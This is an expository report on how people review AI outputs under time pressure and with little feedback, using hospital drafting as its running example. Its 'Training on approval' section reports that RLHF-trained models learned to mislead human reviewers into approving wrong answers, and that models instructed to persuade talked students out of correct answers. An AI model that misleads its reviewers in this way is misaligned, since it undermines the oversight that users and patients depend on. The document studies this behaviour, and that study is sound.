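Suppose one reviewer receives 200 drafts a day and needs six minutes to review each properly. Reviewing them all would take 1,200 minutes, but she has only 480 in an eight-hour day. She can review 40% of the drafts properly or spend 2.4 minutes on each.

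Which of these is better depends on how quickly she finds errors. Suppose 20 of the 200 drafts are wrong and a six-minute review catches 80% of errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows an assumption from the theory of searching for lost objects: each extra minute has the same chance of revealing an error that is still there. Under that assumption, a 2.4-minute review would catch 47% of errors and a 1.5-minute review 33%. In the last row of the table, the reviewer has the imaginary clinic's two-level display, which gives low scores to 40 drafts, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

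| How the reviewer spends 480 minutes | Errors caught out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Six minutes on each of 80 random drafts, none on the rest | 6.4 |
| 2.4 minutes on every draft | 9.5 |
| Six minutes on each of the 40 low-scoring drafts, 1.5 minutes on each of the others | 12.3 |

If she had enough time to review everything properly, she would catch 16 errors. The display therefore makes up for fewer than half of the errors she would miss by spreading her time evenly.

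Short reviews are much less useful if each one starts with a delay. Suppose the reviewer spends the first two minutes of a six-minute review opening the patient's record, leaving four minutes to search for errors. If she spent 2.4 minutes on every draft, she would then catch only three errors. She would do better to review 80 drafts in full, using the display to choose the 40 low-scoring drafts and adding 40 others, which would catch 11.2 errors. A source link that immediately opened the right part of the record would make short reviews worthwhile again.

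A hospital may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded because, as Naito points out, institutions see only the errors that reviewers catch. If the time per draft fell from 6 minutes to 2.4, reviewers would catch 9.5 errors instead of 16, and a manager might conclude that the AI had improved.

Patent examiners provide evidence from real work, though not from reviewing AI outputs. Naito cites research on promotions that reduced the hours examiners had for each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which might explain some of the reduced searching but does not easily explain the lower validity.

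Examiners probably became more lenient because they need a reason to refuse a patent, and they find fewer reasons when they search less. A doctor who sends every draft unless she finds an error would become more lenient in the same way. But if writing a one-line reply is faster than checking a draft, a long queue may lead her to ignore the drafts, including the good ones.

Adding reviewers may help only temporarily if the workload keeps growing. By Naito's calculation, if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them another 2.6 years before they fall behind. A display that halved the time per review would have the same effect. Naito has in mind fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone can use AI to submit more material. Naito describes the capacity condition as a hypothesis that still needs calibrating against real institutions.

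### Time saved by missing errors

Faster reviews can look like a benefit of a confidence display even if they come from less careful checking. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One compares it with company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other reads it, likes it and finishes in six.

Lijo's model estimates the time lost to this kind of misplaced trust. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and sorting out a missed error later takes 600. If at least 8.5% of the drafts are wrong, a reviewer who believes the AI errs one-tenth as often as it does will spend about 12 minutes less on each draft, but she loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the later work is included. If she instead believes the AI errs ten times as often as it does, she loses only about seven minutes. By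 this estimate, a hospital unsure of its confidence scores should prefer scores that are too low.

Lijo tested the idea in a simulation where an AI model, not a person, reviewed AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When the model received the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it received a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. The model had explicit instructions about the costs of checking and of errors, and it tended to check either everything or nothing. A person might follow a stated error rate less closely, so the 22.5% is not a prediction for human reviewers.

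### Deadlines for individual cases

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how a deadline affects experts. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They judged the images first without AI and then again, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

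Participants gave the AI's estimates more weight under time pressure. Their average weight of advice, measured here from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The interface showed the AI's estimate, the cells it had detected and some examples to explain its reasoning, but not its confidence. The experiment therefore did not test whether displaying confidence would have helped participants decide when to follow the AI.

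Time pressure did not clearly increase errors. With the AI's help, estimates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice led participants to reverse a correct judgement about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for DNA sequencing. This happened in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. The estimates in these cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but 19 cases per condition are too few to establish that the mistakes became more serious.

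The increase in weight may also overstate the AI's influence. The measure compares each final estimate with one made at least two weeks earlier, so it includes changes that had nothing to do with the AI. If people's estimates vary more when they are rushed, the measured weight could rise without any increase in the AI's influence. An earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports a similar increase, from 0.49 to 0.55, but it seems to use the same 560 judgements, so it is not a replication.

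Deadlines can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to identify fake hotel reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews and gave no confidence score. In one part of the experiment, participants received a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

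Among people who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT, the time limit reduced both the share of good advice they adopted and the share of bad advice they rejected. If they had simply become more trusting, they would have adopted more of the good advice. The limit also made people hurry more than they needed to. They spent about 20 seconds on each review, compared with about 30 without a limit, and left a third of the allowed time unused.

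### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can try to prevent over-reliance with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The interface might delay the answer, hide it until people ask for it, or require them to give their own answer first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured how much time answering first takes and whether the benefit holds under time pressure.

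Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI alone averaged 0.70 and recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short reason but no confidence score.

In the main experiment, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw a timer for the whole session and a second timer showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The experiment thus combined a queue with a deadline for each case, although people could exceed the 60 seconds.

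| Timers shown? | Which answer came first | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor AI advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The AI's | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No | The person's | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Yes | The AI's | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Yes | The person's | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the AI's answer first, the timers significantly increased how often they followed poor advice. Answering first prevented much of this increase but took 14 more seconds per puzzle. Over 100 puzzles, that is about 23 extra minutes to prevent about six cases of following poor advice. The average score was only two points out of 100 higher when people answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. People who rejected poor advice may often have chosen another poor answer, and they may have rejected some good advice.

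The AI clearly helped people under time pressure in either order. People with timers and no AI scored only 0.51, so withholding the AI's answers altogether to prevent over-reliance would have substantially lowered scores.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between working with and without timers. The timers did not significantly increase over-reliance, possibly because people who had worked with them kept working quickly after they disappeared. If reviewers do the same, a doctor who learns to skim drafts on busy days may keep skimming them on quiet days.

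Cognitive forcing may work best for some people and cases. In an exploratory analysis, participants who often followed poor advice improved from 55% to 70% on hard puzzles when they answered before seeing the AI's answer. The other participants did about equally well in either order, but were faster when they saw the AI's answer first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest using the AI's uncertainty to estimate which cases are hard. A hospital could ask doctors to answer first only when a draft's confidence score is low.

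Even that could take a lot of time for written replies, because a surgeon who writes first loses the time a draft would save. Drafts saved an average of 24 seconds per message in the study by Sharma and colleagues. At that rate, she would lose 80 minutes over 200 messages, plus the time needed to compare her answers with the AI's. Asking her to note only the most important instruction, such as the fasting time, would be quicker but would protect only that part of the reply.

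Answering first can also lead to under-reliance if little time remains to consider the AI's advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people tasks in spatial reasoning and estimating numbers of objects. They separately varied how long people had before their first answer and how long they had to reconsider it after seeing an AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to reconsider, while the effect of having longer before the first answer depended on the task.

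A rushed person may therefore tend to keep whichever answer she already has. If the AI's answer comes first, she accepts too many of its errors, but if her own comes first, she may ignore good advice. This would explain why people in this experiment followed the AI more when they had more time, while in Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment people who saw the AI's answer first followed more poor advice when rushed.

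### Confidence displays under time pressure

To find out whether a display still helps a rushed reviewer, researchers need to vary both the display and the time pressure. Few experiments do this. The closest one with AI predictions varied them together, and two others used maps instead of AI outputs.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, first showed that extra time helps people reject wrong predictions. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, then gave them an AI's predictions, some of which the researchers had reversed. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25.

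In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave two groups 25 seconds to review each low-confidence AI prediction and ten seconds for each high-confidence one. One of these groups also saw whether the confidence was "low" or "high". The table shows how often people were right overall, and how often they were right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| Group | Right when the AI was wrong with low confidence | Right overall |
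|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds for every case | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, same time for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, time divided at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when confidence was low | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time made little difference unless people also saw why they had it. Even with both the extra time and the warning, they did much worse on the AI's low-confidence errors than people who had never seen its predictions. Showing confidence did not significantly improve overall accuracy. By the published figures, about ten of the 40 cases were low-confidence errors. The improvement on those cases should have raised overall accuracy by almost two percentage points compared with giving every case the same time. It rose by only 0.4 points, so people must have lost most of the gain on other cases.

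No group saw the AI's confidence and had the same amount of time for every case, so it is unclear whether the warning would have worked without the extra time. Short time limits also always came with high confidence, which makes it impossible to compare the warning's effect with and without time pressure.

In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020), participants chose helicopter landing sites on maps of mountainous terrain. The study separately varied whether a pattern marked uncertain data and whether participants were under time pressure. Neither the pattern nor the time pressure changed how often they chose correctly. When two sites were equally good, participants who saw the pattern tended to avoid the uncertain site, even though this meant landing further away. The result is only indirect evidence about AI review, because participants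 had no machine-generated answer to accept or reject.

The format of a display may matter more when people are in a hurry. In *Evaluating the impact of visualization of wildfire hazard upon decision-making under uncertainty*, people made decisions using maps that showed wildfire danger in different ways. The format made little difference when they had time to think, but under time pressure they did best with maps that used different colours for different levels of danger. This is a reason to test simple colours against more detailed charts with busy reviewers, though it does not show that either would be better than no display.

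The alarm experiments with a second task are somewhat more encouraging. Graded alarms helped people most clearly when they had a lot of other work, though busy people also checked far fewer of the cases without an alarm.

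## Reviewing when correct answers are rarely known

A doctor reviewing an AI's drafts may never learn which of her decisions were right, even with plenty of time for each draft. If so, she has to judge the AI, and any confidence score on its drafts, by something other than results.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

When people don't find out whether answers were correct, they seem to judge an AI partly by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested this with 301 online workers, who predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer, without learning which predictions were correct.

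Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases. The AI gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group, but it was right on exactly 70% in every group. All three groups then saw identical predictions on ten harder cases. Workers in the 100% group, whose AI had agreed with them most, switched to its answer significantly more often than workers in the 40% group. They also thought the AI was more accurate, and they tended to follow it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

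A reviewer's agreement with an AI is only weak evidence of the AI's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 63% of questions and both are wrong on 3%, so they agree on 66%. If the AI were right on only 60%, they would agree on 54%. The second AI makes four times as many errors, but its agreement rate with the reviewer is only 12 percentage points lower. Over 20 questions, the reviewer would agree with the better AI about 13 times and the worse one about 11 times, on average. About a quarter of the time, the worse AI would agree with her at least as often as the better one.

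The reviewer can sensibly look only at questions she feels sure about if her confidence is justified. If she is right on 95% of those questions, she will agree with the better AI on 86% of them and the worse one on 59%. But people can be confidently wrong. The popular answer was wrong on six of Lu and Yin's 20 "confident" cases, and the AI that always gave the popular answer made the same six mistakes.

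When a reviewer judges AIs by how often they agree with her, shared mistakes can make the worse AI look better. An AI that is right 70% of the time and makes exactly her mistakes agrees with her on everything, while one that is right 90% of the time can agree with her on 80% at most. A surgeon who wrongly believes that cataract patients must fast for six hours would mark that error as correct in every draft.

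In another of their experiments, people who had felt sure about most of the cases on which they agreed with the AI relied on it less after it disagreed with them on other cases they felt sure about. People who had been unsure about most of the cases on which they agreed with it did not rely on it significantly less after such disagreements. A reviewer who is new to a subject might therefore keep relying on the AI just as much after it contradicts one of the few things she knows.

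### Learning how accurate the AI has been

How often the AI agreed with people mattered much less once they knew its accuracy. Lu and Yin repeated their first experiment with 466 other workers, but told them after the first 20 cases that the AI had got either 50% or 80% of those cases right. Workers then relied significantly more on the more accurate AI, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect.

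Seeing an accuracy figure can also lead people to give less weight to confidence scores. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people the same speed-dating task. They varied the AI's stated accuracy on earlier data (60% or 90%), its actual accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%) and its confidence scores (50–80% or 80–100%). Participants learned the AI's accuracy on the first 20 cases before they judged another 20.

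On the second 20 cases, people with high scores thought the predictions more likely to be right but did not follow them more often. People who had learned that their AI got 95% of the first 20 cases right switched to its answers more often than those who had learned it got 55% right, by three-quarters of a standard deviation. The accuracy on earlier data had an effect about a quarter as large.

Zhang and colleagues found that people followed an AI more on its more confident predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin did not test this, because they compared one group that saw only low confidence scores with another that saw only high ones.

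Relying so heavily on 20 cases is risky. An AI that gets 19 of 20 right could be as little as 75% accurate in the long run, and one that gets 11 right could be as much as 77% accurate. A doctor who has caught two mistakes in her first 20 drafts knows very little about how many to expect in the next thousand.

### Feedback on individual answers

In most research on human-AI teams, participants have little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten studies gave any participants that feedback.

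People working with AI performed an estimated 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone in results without feedback, and 0.12 above that baseline in results with feedback. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, with performance 0.31 below the baseline without feedback and 0.30 above it with feedback. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps people need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they can use them well.

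None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies that gave it could explain their better results. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did. In that study, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then got an AI's advice on five of them. For each student, the AI argued either for the right answer on all of the first four or for the wrong answer on all four. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the AI always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure about.

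| Among students who could talk with the AI | Gave up their right answer after good advice on the first four | Gave up their right answer after bad advice on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong AI as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one, yet it persuaded them almost as often (89% compared with 90%). They seem to have had some sense that it was unreliable but not to have acted on it.

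With feedback, students learned to doubt a bad AI after only four questions. But the AI's answer to the fifth question was always wrong, and students who had seen it get the first four right followed it most often. Feedback taught them how much to trust the AI in general, which made them more likely to accept a good AI's mistakes. To avoid that, they would have needed to learn which kinds of question it got wrong, and four questions are too few for that.

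### Patients' outcomes as feedback

Doctors rarely learn whether an AI's output was correct. At best they see what happens to the patient and must judge the AI from that. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could do this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

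In both experiments, the patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. Afterwards, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Drug | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
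| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and their decisions helped make the labels look right. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. On average, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would have recovered, because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, but each left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

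A hospital's reviewers could make the same mistake. If they look more closely at patients whom an AI marks as high-risk, they will find more problems among them, even if the marks are random.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. The study had no group without labels. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the AI may not have caused the belief that the useless drug worked. The difference between the two ratings is better evidence of the labels' effect.

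### When errors are rare

Feedback is also scarce when the AI is very good, because most drafts contain no errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags. People who seldom find a target tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report one.

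The second habit can greatly increase missed errors without any loss of skill. For example, a reviewer might reject 80% of wrong drafts and 20% of right ones. If she becomes more lenient and rejects only 5% of right drafts, but her ability to tell right drafts from wrong ones (d′) stays the same, she will reject about 52% of wrong drafts.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose ten of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The stricter reviewer catches eight errors but throws away 198 good drafts, while the more lenient one catches about five and throws away about 50. Leniency is better unless missing an error is more than about 50 times as bad as discarding a good draft, which it could easily be if the error is a dangerous reply to a patient.

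The lenient reviewer finds only five errors in 1,000 drafts, so she may estimate the error rate at 0.5%, half its real value, and become even more lenient.

A confidence display splits the queue into parts with different error rates. If it flags 50 of the 1,000 drafts and six of the errors are among them, 12% of the flagged drafts are wrong, so a reviewer who reads them will find errors often enough to stay alert. But only four of the other 950 are wrong, or about 0.4%, compared with 1% for the whole queue, so she is probably less likely to notice errors there than she would be without the display.

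### Training on approval

If nobody knows the correct answers, developers may train an AI on what reviewers approve. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give answers that people prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects reviewers' judgements. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about reading passages and to programming problems, then compared the judgements with known correct answers.

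The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had intended to make them misleading. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong, ten in obvious ways that reviewers catch 90% of the time and ten in subtle ways that they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers approve nine of the 20 wrong answers. Training the AI on their approval mainly penalises obvious errors, so afterwards it might make two obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. It is still wrong 20 times, but reviewers now approve about 15 of the wrong answers. A hospital that trained its drafting model on which replies doctors sent unedited could get the same result, since doctors sometimes send faulty drafts unchanged.

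Jones and colleagues' later experiment suggests that an AI's arguments can make a wrong answer much more convincing. When the AI could discuss the last question with students, 42% gave up their right answer, compared with 17% when it only stated the wrong one. Unlike Wen and colleagues' models, these were instructed to persuade, so the result shows how persuasive current models can be, not how often ordinary training makes them persuasive. The earlier study also had time limits, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

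### When experts disagree

Some outputs have no agreed correct answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers compare pairs of research proposals on AI safety and say which was better. They let the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. Even then, estimated agreement between people was 77% on the remaining 92 pairs, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

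Disagreement would presumably have been greater without the discussion and the filtering. A reviewer in a field like this can't use one colleague's opinion as ground truth, because another colleague might well say the opposite. It is also unclear what 80% confidence would mean. A developer could define it as an 80% chance that an experienced researcher would agree, and test that, but researchers can agree on a wrong answer.

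Many medical replies include some advice with no known correct answer, such as how long to wait before washing one's hair after cataract surgery. A hospital could still score draft replies on the points that do have one, such as doses and fasting times, and ask several doctors about the rest.

### Spot checks

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of outputs as thoroughly as possible, but the sample has to be large. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 30 outputs is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so finding none is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. But if an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 30 will still contain no errors about one time in five.

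When a hospital's checks find no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% standard, is roughly three divided by the number of checks. Ruling out an error rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 checks without an error. These figures assume that a check always finds an error if there is one. The table gives the highest plausible error rate, at the same standard, when checks can miss errors.

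| Checks with no error found | Checks find every error | Checks find 80% | Checks find a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 12% | 29% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.2% | 3% |

The last column corresponds to the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, who missed two-thirds of the errors. The hospital would learn very little from spot checks by people reviewing at their usual speed. Doing 300 checks at five minutes each takes 25 hours, and better checks take longer. If the company then updates the model, the old sample no longer represents the system in use.

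The person checking should answer the question herself before she sees the draft, or look up the source, since otherwise she may just agree with the draft. The sample must also include drafts that nobody flagged. Reviewers already look at the flagged drafts, so a hospital is least likely to discover errors in the rest.

### Planted errors

Planting known errors among the AI's outputs measures how well a reviewer catches them, while spot checks measure the AI's own accuracy. In airport screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener immediately whether she noticed. This makes targets less rare, gives her feedback and shows her employer how many weapons she catches.

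A hospital could do the same with drafts. Suppose it adds 40 drafts with known errors to 1,000 ordinary ones, and a doctor catches 28 of the 40, or 70%. If she also finds seven real errors in the ordinary drafts, there were probably about ten, and she missed about three. This estimate is rough because, with only 40 known errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer catches only 35% of real errors, the 7 she found were out of 20, and she missed 13. Swapping two numbers in a draft is easy, but inventing an omission as subtle as the missing pregnancy question takes a doctor's time.

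Planting errors has other drawbacks. Reviewers spend time on drafts that help no patient, and the software must keep planted errors from reaching patients. Seeing errors more often may also make reviewers reject more good drafts. That is the intended effect if they had become too lenient, but the hospital should count the good drafts they reject as well as the errors they catch.

### Why calibration needs correct answers

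Confirming that a confidence score is calibrated requires correct answers for the same kind of case. Suppose an AI shows 90% beside each of 100 drafts about cataracts and 100 about diabetes, but 90 of the cataract drafts are right and only 60 of the diabetes drafts are. No calculation that uses only the drafts and their scores can reveal this difference, because the same drafts and scores could appear whether the diabetes advice was right or wrong.

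Correct answers about cataracts would not help either, since they show only how the score behaves on cataracts. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) similarly notes that accuracy measured on one set of data is unreliable for cases unlike those in it. A hospital that buys a score calibrated elsewhere has to test it on its own patients.

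A hospital needs about 250 drafts marked 80% confident, all with known answers, to check that such drafts are right between 75% and 85% of the time. It needs a separate sample for every other confidence level it wants to check.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much the value of expressing doubt can depend on already knowing which answers are wrong. The researchers had 210 people judge recorded games in which an AI picked puzzle pieces from a person's description. People who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell them from right ones. When the researchers added precise descriptions of the chosen pieces, along with expressions of doubt on choices they knew were wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But expressions of doubt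 could do more harm than good when they were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right choices from wrong ones.

Ordinary reviewing also provides few correct answers for high-confidence outputs. If doctors check only drafts below the clinic's 93.75% threshold, they don't learn how often the drafts above it are right. Under deferral, nobody checks the outputs that the organisation accepts automatically. High scores, which people rely on most, could therefore become badly overconfident without anyone finding out. To detect this, the hospital would have to keep checking a random sample of its most confident drafts, even though most of those checks would find no errors.
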